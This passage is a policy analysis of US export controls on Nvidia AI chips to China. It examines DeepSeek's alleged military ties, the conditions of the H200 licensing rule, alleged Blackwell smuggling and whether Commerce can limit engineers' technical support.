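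Reuters' *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reported a more serious allegation in June 2025, from a senior State Department official who spoke anonymously. The official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations that went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models. DeepSeek had allegedly provided technology services to military research institutes, and its name allegedly appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the procurement figures. A State Department spokesperson repeated the main charge to Reuters in October. Moolenaar did not use these allegations in January, although they would have linked DeepSeek to the military more directly than the hospitals did.

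The joint report contains evidence of a direct relationship between the military and another developer, Zhipu. According to IANS, people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. The committees took this as a sign that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, though they expressed only "moderate confidence" in that conclusion. They did not report what the visitors discussed. IANS described no comparable finding about DeepSeek.

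Nvidia's chance of learning about military use depended on whether DeepSeek helped the military directly or military units downloaded its models themselves. If units downloaded the models, DeepSeek may not have known, and Nvidia could have questioned it for months without finding out. This supports Moolenaar's view that military use is hard to foresee, but it also means that customer checks would have failed, including the more rigorous ones he wanted. If DeepSeek did serve military institutes, a persistent supplier had at least some chance of discovering it.

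Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek's "true nature" became clear only after Nvidia had worked with it. But according to Bloomberg, Nvidia's communications continued until May 2025, about two months after the South China Morning Post and FDD reported that military hospitals were using DeepSeek. Nvidia therefore had some public warning in those last weeks, but it came too late to affect V3, which DeepSeek had finished training in 2024.

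### Military-civil fusion and the intelligence law

Moolenaar argued that military-civil fusion makes it "impossible to distinguish between commercial and military entities" in China. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. Under Xi, the state also wants civilian companies to compete for military contracts. Officials now use the term less often in public, but the aims have not changed.

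The policy gives companies opportunities and incentives to work for the military, but it does not make every company a supplier. Successful bidders can gain subsidies, prestige and access to further contracts that the military does not advertise. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the changes they found in military buying.

Moolenaar also wrote that Chinese law "compels all entities to cooperate with state intelligence". He did not name a statute, but he most likely meant the 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Military intelligence bodies are among the agencies that can ask for this help. Reuters noted in June 2025 that companies operating in China must give the government data on request.

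The secrecy requirement matters most to an exporter. A customer that has received such a request would break the law by disclosing it, so its written assurance is less reliable. But the duty covers intelligence work and does not require a company to build weapons or bid for army contracts. It also applies to every company in China, so it does not help an exporter decide which customers are riskier.

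### Should exporters treat every Chinese company as a possible military supplier?

McFaul and colleagues provide the best data on this question, and both sides can cite it. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The vast majority of these companies were not under American sanctions, so an exporter who only checked customers against official lists would have approved most of them.

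The case for suspecting every buyer is stronger when military buyers hide their purchases. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a report for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, traced a network of 374 companies and institutions. Military buyers increasingly used intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing time, and records often concealed that supposedly domestic servers contained American chips. Refusing every buyer is the safest policy if sellers cannot detect such arrangements and one wrong sale puts chips in military hands.

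McFaul and Bresnick write that commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and that the military then uses those models. Better chips for the labs therefore mean better tools for the military, whatever the labs intend. This is the best version of Moolenaar's position because it holds even if the customer is honest, with no secret contract or false certificate. But it applies only to the few companies that develop leading models, not to a bank that wants chips to detect fraud.

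However, military AI contracts are quite concentrated. Twenty-five organisations won 23 percent of them, and 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes tied to the defence sector. The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Including losing bidders, the data covers only 3,789 organisations, a very small part of Chinese business, although secret contracts would add to that number.

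Researchers also identified these suppliers from public records, so telling them apart from other companies is difficult but not impossible. If the United States treated every Chinese company as military, a firm would gain nothing by staying away from the army, and an exporter would gain nothing by investigating its customers. McFaul and colleagues recommend using evidence to restrict military access while letting harmless cooperation continue. Moolenaar's "impossible" is too strong for customers but much closer to the truth for open-weight models, because nobody can control who downloads them.

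### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia responded to the letter in a statement to Reuters, saying that "China has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and put the surplus in the millions. It did not deny that the military used DeepSeek. It added that it would be "nonsensical" for the American military to use Chinese technology, and equally so for China's military to depend on American technology. Nvidia had used the line about domestic chips in October 2025, and it repeated the whole statement to The New York Times in June 2026 for *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

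Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a similar argument on CNN on 13 July 2025. According to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO downplays China risks ahead of Beijing trip* (2025), he said "we don't have to worry about" the Chinese military using American technology because "they simply can't rely on it". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech* reports his reasons: Washington could limit the supply at any time, and China already had plenty of computing capacity in its own supercomputers.

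Moolenaar quoted only Huang's words "we don't have to worry" and left out the reason Huang gave. He also introduced the quote with "even now, despite mounting evidence", although Huang had spoken six months before the letter and three months before the Jamestown study came out.

Huang's reasoning is sensible for weapons, since a military should not build one around a part that its rival can withhold. But a military can still use such parts for research, and Chinese units have openly tried to buy them. WireScreen examined more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. In about 540 cases the buyers named specific chips, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The New York Times reported that units working on nuclear explosive simulations and offensive cyberattacks were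 among those seeking Nvidia's technology. A cyber unit wanted four servers with A100 chips that could run a password-cracking program.

The records include suppliers' agreements to deliver but not final deliveries, so they cannot show how many chips the military received. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

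Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, dismissed the quantities the military had requested, telling The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically use 100,000 chips or more. That is a poor standard here, because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and Nvidia itself advertised a single server with eight H200s as enough to run R1. A few dozen chips can be useful to a military laboratory, but Chinese manufacturers could probably supply that many, which supports Nvidia's main point.

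### Would a national shortage leave the military short?

In a letter of 12 December, six weeks before the DeepSeek letter, Moolenaar argued that China was desperately short of advanced chips. The letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, focused on Huawei's flagship AI chip, the Ascend 910C. Its main components came from abroad, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. After American officials acted against this, Huawei had to rely on production in China. Moolenaar doubted that it could make the 910C there in quantity, or at all, because export controls had denied Chinese factories the necessary equipment and memory. He pointed out that Huawei planned to have its next chip, the 910D, made in China with an older process, and that the new chip would be less capable than the 910C.

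He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing the capacity of SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, to give Huawei priority. He wrote that DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips to continue training. If all this was right, the claim of "millions to spare" was hard to believe.

Estimates for 2026 better support Nvidia's case. Moolenaar's letter mentions one that influenced the White House, which put the number of 910Cs Huawei could make that year at "a few million". In June The New York Times reported that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, also expected Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026. These forecasts count chips but don't account for each chip's performance. Moolenaar had pointed out in December that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to match one of Nvidia's best systems. China could therefore make millions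 of chips and still have too little computing power for its AI companies.

Even with a shortage, the military may have enough chips. One percent of two million chips would be 20,000, nearly ten times the number on which DeepSeek trained V3. If Beijing can ration a factory's capacity in favour of Huawei, it can presumably put the armed forces ahead of an internet company, in which case commercial developers would bear most of the shortage. The Jamestown study is consistent with this, since Cheung and Lau found that military researchers valued DeepSeek partly because it could run on weaker Chinese chips.

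Some evidence suggests that the shortage of American chips has affected the military anyway. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the military's cyber force, failed to complete some purchases of American chips after the controls of 2022 and 2023 and had to advertise them again in another form, according to The New York Times. A colonel at the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. But researchers may simply prefer hardware and software they already know, and old stock could explain many of the applications.

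Nvidia is therefore probably right that China's military can run its systems on Chinese chips, and Moolenaar had good grounds for saying in December that Chinese AI developers were short of better ones. These positions are compatible because the military's AI depends on models from companies such as DeepSeek as well as on the chips it owns, and those companies can make better models with more American chips. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reported in July that Beijing had allowed some of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to buy H200s. The Pentagon had identified Alibaba as a Chinese military company the month before.

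## What does the H200 rule require, and would it have stopped the DeepSeek case?

The H200 rule would probably not have stopped the military use that Moolenaar described. Most of its conditions concern who owns, holds or rents the chips, whereas the military hospitals in his examples were running models that anyone can download. One condition restricts what happens to trained models, but BIS wrote it for companies that rent out computing power, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that buys chips only for its own use.

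### Which chips and sales qualify

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data to and from memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second, according to a source cited in Moolenaar's 14 January letter. Both figures are about three-quarters of the limit.

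*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, explains why both limits matter. Processing performance determines how quickly and cheaply a company can train a model. Bandwidth helps with large models, especially mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V3.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened case-by-case review only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip for China to fit the limits. The chips must also go directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from other countries and for Chinese-owned data centres abroad. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out in *The New AI Chip Export Policy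 to China* that this keeps Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but has the drawback that they will use all the chips inside China.

An exporter must meet nine requirements, which BIS listed in paragraph (dd) of supplement 2 to part 748 of the export regulations. First, the exporter must give BIS the chip's specifications and the number it has shipped to American customers. The exporter can apply by promising to submit the full certificate before the chips leave the country, so BIS may approve a sale before anyone has certified its safeguards.

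### American supply and the 50 percent cap

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that the sales will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Moolenaar doubted that anyone could meet this condition, because the H200 and Blackwell use the same scarce memory. In his letter of 14 January he wrote that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three leading memory makers, had all confirmed that the shortage would last through 2026.

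*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that the supply problem goes beyond memory. TSMC makes the H200 on the same process and packaging lines as Blackwell, and its chief executive had said that advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix, which has roughly 60 percent of the market for the fast memory these chips use, had sold its whole output through 2026. On a literal reading of the rule, then, Nvidia could hardly build any new H200s for China without affecting American supply. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", which gives exporters some room to argue that a wait is ordinary.

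The number of chips affected depends on a separate condition that Moolenaar did not discuss in that letter. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. CNAS worked out what this would mean for the H200:

| Step | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Estimated sales by Nvidia | 2,000,000 |
| Share sold to American customers, assumed to be 85 percent | 1,700,000 |
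| Half of that, the most China could buy | 850,000 |

That would be enough for more than 400 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. McGuire put the cap at around a million because he assumed American customers had bought all two million. The cap also rises by one chip for every two Nvidia sells in the United States. IAPS expected it to grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter for a time, including AMD's. CNAS expected little growth because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. The cap would be close to zero for a chip made only for China, as the H800 was.

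Lawyers could disagree about whether the cap applies to each licence separately or to all licences together. The text of the rule refers to the total exported to China or Macau, without tying it to one licence, but the law firm Covington (2026) describes the cap as applying to chips exported "under the license". If each licence had its own cap, Nvidia could obtain several and send China up to the limit under each one, so only a running total makes the cap meaningful.

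The cap reduces the memory problem Moolenaar raised. To fill the Chinese orders he cited, Nvidia would have had to build at least 1.3 million more H200s. But if China can buy only 850,000, Nvidia could supply about 700,000 from stock and build about 150,000. Chips in stock already contain their memory, so selling them would take none from Blackwell production, though American customers might want some of that stock too. The estimate of the cap has been reasonably close to actual approvals. CNAS estimated a cap equivalent to 890,000 H200s for Nvidia and AMD together, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the two companies' chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

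BIS would find it hard to prove that a supply certificate was false. IAPS points out that an American company with a delayed order could complain, but would have to show that a Chinese order had caused the delay. Chip factories have no similar reason to report how they divide their capacity, and BIS cannot see their order books.

### Conditions on the customer

The exporter must promise that no military end user, military-intelligence body, or company on the Entity List or under certain American sanctions will buy the chips or use them remotely. It must also confirm that the chips are not for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. American export regulations define military end users broadly, to include armed forces, national police and any organisation whose activities are intended to support military uses.

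The other conditions are meant to help BIS check this promise, but they mostly require paperwork. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that the buyer would use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. The binding text only requires the exporter to obtain a description of those procedures and send it to BIS. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security. The rule sets no minimum standard for either.

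The exporter must also list the customers who will rent the chips remotely if they or their parent companies are based in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran. BIS could check these names against its own information, but the exporter has to get them from the Chinese buyer. CNAS doubts that a company such as Alibaba would screen and report customers against the Communist Party's wishes, and Chinese law can require companies to keep intelligence requests secret.

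These checks may miss even basic facts about a buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reported in November 2026 on two approved buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. Asking for a description of physical security should have raised questions about a company with an empty office.

### The American laboratory test and the tariff

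Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, though it may test a sample it picks from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated in the application. This protects against an exporter sending a more powerful chip than BIS approved, but it provides no information about the customer.

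The chips must enter the United States for the test, which also exposes them to the 25 percent import tariff. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026) applied the tariff to the chips' value from 15 January. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through on the way to China. American customs normally refunds most of the duty on goods that a company imports and then exports, but Trump ruled out refunds for this tariff.

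This roundabout method has a legal purpose. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering licence applications. An import tariff may avoid both problems. IAPS thought a court might still reject the arrangement, but that Nvidia and AMD were unlikely to sue because they benefit from it.

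IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion. Spread over 900,000 chips, that is $7,500 each, which implies a value of $30,000 per chip. The tariff raises costs for either Nvidia or its customers, but the rate is the same whether the buyer is a bank or a company linked to the army.

### The DeepSeek case under the rule

Suppose a civilian Chinese laboratory with a clean record buys H200s under a licence, uses them to train a model, and publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters). An army hospital then downloads the weights and runs the model on its own servers. This is close to Moolenaar's account of DeepSeek, except that DeepSeek used H800s and the H200 rule did not yet exist.

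The sale would satisfy the military condition because the hospital, which is a military end user as part of the army, never owns the laboratory's H200s or connects to them. The laboratory doesn't rent out its chips, so it has no remote customers to screen or list. Good physical security would keep thieves out of its data centre but would not prevent the download.

Only paragraph (dd)(1)(vii) deals with trained models. It requires the exporter to verify that the buyer "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to any end user not named in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. The buyer must also not give military or other barred users direct or indirect remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Both promises seem to fit the DeepSeek case well.

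But the condition applies only if the buyer or end user provides infrastructure as a service, which normally means renting out computing power on which customers run their own software. Covington and IAPS both read it this way. McGuire's summary lists the promise on weights without this qualification, as if it applied to every sale. On the ordinary reading, a laboratory that keeps all its chips for its own use doesn't have to promise anything about its weights.

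The condition could be read more widely. In its introduction to the rule, BIS described infrastructure as a service as "including AI model training and inference", and DeepSeek runs inference for customers when it offers a chatbot and sells access to its models. If that counts, DeepSeek would have to make the promises on weights and algorithms. But a customer who sends questions to a finished model doesn't control the computing infrastructure in the usual sense, and BIS did not define infrastructure as a service in the binding text. An exporter could therefore reasonably conclude that the condition did not apply.

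Even where the condition applies, publishing weights may not count as transferring them. The best argument that it does is that publication makes the weights available to everyone, including users the licence does not name. If that were allowed, a company could avoid the restriction by publishing. However, American export regulations generally do not control published technology and software, and "end user" usually means someone who uses the exported item, here the chip.

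BIS has dealt with this question explicitly before. Its January 2025 framework required licences for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but excluded open-weight ones, according to the law firm King & Spalding's guide, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration later abandoned that framework. The H200 rule contains no such exclusion, which suggests that publication may count as a transfer, but BIS may also have overlooked the issue. Even without that exclusion, the 2025 rule would not have covered DeepSeek-V3. Its pre-training took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations (250 billion for each of 14.8 trillion tokens), less than 4% of the threshold.

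Under the rule's wording, a laboratory that rents H200s from Alibaba is a customer of an infrastructure service, so Alibaba's supplier must verify the laboratory's promises on weights. Nobody has to verify those promises if the laboratory buys the chips itself. A laboratory with its own data centre would therefore have more freedom to publish than a smaller competitor that rents.

| What the military unit does | If the laboratory owns the H200s and rents out none | If the laboratory rents the H200s from a cloud company |
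|---|---|---|
| Runs its own programs on the chips | Barred | Barred |
| Uses the laboratory's model through its website | Unclear; depends on whether this is remote access to the chips | Barred |
| Downloads the published model | No condition applies | Probably barred |

The military use that Moolenaar described is in the bottom row. BIS could still refuse DeepSeek a licence, because case-by-case review lets officials reject even a complete application. But they would need a reason to suspect DeepSeek, and Moolenaar argued that the public record contained none.

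By 2026, a US official had alleged that DeepSeek willingly helped China's military. If BIS believed this when reviewing an application to sell to DeepSeek, it could treat the company as a military end user. The rule might therefore stop that sale but allow one to a similar laboratory that had not yet attracted attention.

None of the nine requirements covers technical support. An exporter does not have to tell BIS whether its engineers will help the buyer use the chips efficiently, and Moolenaar did not ask the department to change that.

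### What clarifying guidance could add

BIS could answer Moolenaar's request for guidance most directly by stating that publishing weights counts as transferring them. It could also explain whether a military unit that uses a hosted chatbot has remote access to the chips that run it. It could set minimum standards for know-your-customer checks and list warning signs, such as military procurement notices that name a chip buyer's products.

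However, guidance could not easily extend the promise on weights to every buyer, because the rule's text limits it to buyers and users involved in renting out computing. To do that, BIS would have to amend the rule or write the promise into individual licences. Moolenaar asked only for guidance, so even a helpful reply from the department might have left the main gap open.

A ban on publication would make DeepSeek choose between H200s and its open-weight releases. If it chose the chips, military units could no longer download its new models without its help. They could still use V3 and R1, which DeepSeek cannot recall, and open models that other companies trained on different chips. DeepSeek could also give the military its new models privately, and American officials might never find out.

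Public releases would be much easier to monitor than private copies, but officials would still have to show which chips a laboratory had used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, describes a way to find traces of the hardware in a model's weights. The method can distinguish Blackwell chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, but it cannot distinguish an H200 from an H800 or the main version of the H100, all Hopper chips. A laboratory accused of publishing a model trained on licensed H200s could say that it had used its old H800s, and officials could not disprove this from the weights.

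CNAS suggested that BIS require location verification, which would help show whether a chip had moved to another data centre. Nvidia had reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. Location verification would help when a buyer secretly passes chips to the army. The DeepSeek case was a different problem because the chips could stay where they were.

### Would anything short of refusal work?

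McGuire argued that no enforceable policy could both allow large sales and protect national security. If BIS applied the rule faithfully, he wrote, it would probably block most or all exports, and if loosely, it would not address the reasons for having controls. He concluded that the United States should refuse to export any AI chips to China. Moolenaar came close to the same conclusion in his letter but did not ask for a ban.

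The case for refusal rests largely on the difficulty of enforcing the rule after delivery. IAPS noted that the H200 has no "kill-switch", so BIS cannot turn off a chip when a buyer breaks its promises. BIS can threaten to stop future sales, but a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips may not need more. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* (2026) adds that exporters cannot confirm where the chips are or make Chinese cloud companies screen their customers. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman who welcomed the rule, said it would be only as good as the willingness to enforce it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

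BIS could keep more leverage by licensing small batches and making each one depend on how the buyer had used the last. A company waiting for its next 10,000 chips has more to lose than one that already has 200,000. This approach would work best against violations that American officials can see, such as a banned publication, but would do little about a secret arrangement with a military unit.

Refusal also has limits, since it would not remove DeepSeek's existing models from military servers or stop DeepSeek from training new ones on other chips. Its main effect would be to leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power, possibly much less. IAPS estimated that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent relative to what it would otherwise have in 2026. McGuire is right that conditions cannot prevent the military from benefiting at all from American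 chips, because even an honest laboratory can publish a model that the army finds useful. Stricter conditions could help with the narrower aim of keeping the chips themselves out of military hands, but they would not be fully reliable.

### The Blackwell allegation

The H200 rule's conditions bind only exporters who apply for a licence, and DeepSeek may have obtained chips better than the H200 without one. On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official believed the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

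Two months earlier, the news outlet The Information had described one possible route to China. In its account, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), data centres in countries that could lawfully buy Blackwells first installed the chips. After companies that develop server equipment had inspected them, someone took the installations apart and shipped the chips to China. An inspection on delivery would not catch this, because the chips would still be where they were supposed to be.

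Unemployment Labs later found technical evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwells. Developers usually start training from random numbers, and how a chip generates them depends on its design. The researchers recovered traces of the starting numbers from published weights and looked for chip layouts that would reproduce them. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips, whereas V3 matched Hopper. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

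This makes the official's claim about Blackwells much more credible, if the official meant V4. It does not confirm where the chips were or show that anyone broke the law. The traces identify the chips that created the starting weights, and DeepSeek most likely used the same kind for the training that followed. But it could have rented them in another country, and the Commerce Department did not issue its rule against remote use by Chinese AI companies until 16 November 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). American officials also worried that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026).

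McGuire told Reuters that companies that openly violated export controls could not be expected to obey conditions on military use. His reasoning holds if DeepSeek smuggled the chips, but less clearly if it rented them abroad. Saif Khan, another former White House official, said that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled chips showed how badly China lacked domestic chips, and that H200 sales would be a "lifeline".

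The allegation also shows that a ban can be evaded, since Blackwells were already barred from China. Unemployment Labs estimated that DeepSeek needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells to train the larger version of V4, while the H200 cap would allow Chinese companies to buy about 850,000 chips. Each Blackwell is more powerful than an H200, but even an imperfectly enforced ban could keep far more computing power out of China than DeepSeek appears to have obtained by evading it.

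## Could Commerce limit technical support as well as chip sales?

The Commerce Department can limit technical support and already does in a few narrow cases, but probably none of them covered Nvidia's help to DeepSeek in 2024. American export law mainly controls goods, software and technical information. It restricts Americans' services only when these would help with certain weapons, foreign military intelligence or advanced chip making in China. Moolenaar did not ask for wider limits, but he wrote in the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, that Nvidia's support let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from "deprecated" H800s. If he was right, a policy based only on the number of chips sold does not account for part of what China gains from them.

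Suppose an Nvidia engineer tunes a Chinese laboratory's communication library, the software that passes data between chips during training. Each training step takes ten seconds, and the chips spend four of those waiting for data. If the engineer makes two seconds of the data transfer overlap with calculation, the step takes eight seconds and the laboratory can do 25 percent more training in the same time. On 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, that is equivalent to adding about 512 chips that would not appear on any export licence.

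### Goods, software and information

BIS's regulations cover goods and "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer can export technology by sending a file or explaining it in a meeting. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains that the regulations concentrate on goods and technology rather than services. The long-standing exceptions are restrictions on Americans' work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

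What the engineer shares therefore matters more than how long the job takes. Sending unpublished design information about a restricted chip to China would require a licence. Published software and information do not need one, because the regulations exclude material that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. If the engineer installs a library that Nvidia publishes and explains settings described in its public manual, the laboratory receives nothing that BIS controls.

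Much support probably falls between these cases. An engineer might use unpublished knowledge of how the chip behaves to write a version of the library for one customer. BIS would then have to decide whether that knowledge was controlled, and its rules are generally stricter about designing and making advanced chips than about programming them.

### Limits on what Americans may do

Section 744.6 of the regulations can apply even when nobody exports anything. The official online text, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids Americans and American companies to support certain activities without a licence. "Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of those activities. Tuning a library is clearly a service, so whether the section covers it depends on who benefits from it and what the engineer knows.

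The list covers only nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, and military intelligence in China and several other countries. BIS added military intelligence in January 2021 through its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), and it reviews license applications for supporting it with a presumption of denial. Military intelligence is much narrower than the military as a whole, so an American who helped an army hospital run DeepSeek's models would not normally be covered, although hospitals were among Moolenaar's main examples.

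In October 2022 BIS used the same section to restrict Americans' work at Chinese chip plants. Normally, a person breaks section 744.6 only if they know about a forbidden use. But BIS can also require a licence by informing people that an activity could involve such a use. BIS gave this notice to all Americans at once, covering the supply or servicing of certain equipment for plants in China that make advanced chips, even if the equipment was foreign and outside American export controls. An engineer who knew that a plant made such chips then needed a licence to service that equipment, even without knowing of any weapons use.

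BIS later narrowed these limits. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes changes in October 2023 meant to stop American companies from supporting advanced Chinese chip making while avoiding unintended effects. The limits now exclude clerical work, published information, and individual Americans employed by companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, but they still apply to American companies themselves. BIS also reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, if an uncontrolled product can do the same job as the controlled one.

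The chip-plant rule is a good legal precedent for restricting engineers' work on AI training, but such a restriction would be harder to enforce. A chip plant is large, and its machines need regular servicing from a few specialised suppliers. An engineer can tune a communication library remotely from another country, and the laboratory can continue training without that help, though more slowly.

### The unfinished 2024 proposal

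In December 2022 Congress gave BIS wider authority over Americans' work for foreign military, security and intelligence services. In July 2024 BIS proposed using much of that authority in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The rule would have required Americans to get a licence to support military end users, military production or intelligence bodies in China, Macau and other places under American arms embargoes. Help to an army hospital would presumably have needed a licence, but help to a civilian laboratory would not have needed one merely because the army later downloaded the laboratory's models.

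In the proposal, BIS also wrote that its limits on support had never been meant to cover activities involving published material or the results of fundamental research, and it proposed adding this exclusion to the regulations. The current regulations state the exclusion only for the chip-plant limits. A lawyer could cite BIS's statement to argue that helping a Chinese military-intelligence unit with a public software library is lawful, but relying on that argument would be risky.

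BIS took comments until 27 September 2024 and had not adopted the proposal by August 2026, when section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* reported that BIS's target date had moved from July 2024 to August 2025. The firm described the next step as a proposed rule rather than a final one, so BIS may have intended to redraft the proposal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the subject was still on the bureau's agenda in September 2025.

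In November 2026 BIS introduced a control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, using the section number that the 2024 draft had set aside for intelligence bodies. The control covers related software and technology as well as chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An engineer who sends unpublished code to such a data centre may therefore need a licence. But the opening summary of the rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not mention any general limit on engineers' services.

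### The May 2025 statement on AI training

BIS came closest to regulating this kind of help on 13 May 2025, when it published its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. It listed activities that may need a licence, including any support from an American who knows that the work may help train a model for a company headquartered in China.

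That item describes almost everything an Nvidia engineer could do for a Chinese laboratory's training run, but BIS applies the list only when the American also knows that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement therefore leaves an engineer free to help a laboratory that appears to be civilian, as DeepSeek did to Nvidia.

The statement still increased Nvidia's legal risk. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that the statement is guidance rather than regulation, but can give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS warned companies not to avoid learning facts that would require them to get a licence. After May 2025, a supplier who saw signs of intelligence work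 at a customer would have had more difficulty claiming not to know about it. BIS added that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if the company had broken no rule.

### Did any of this cover Nvidia's help in 2024?

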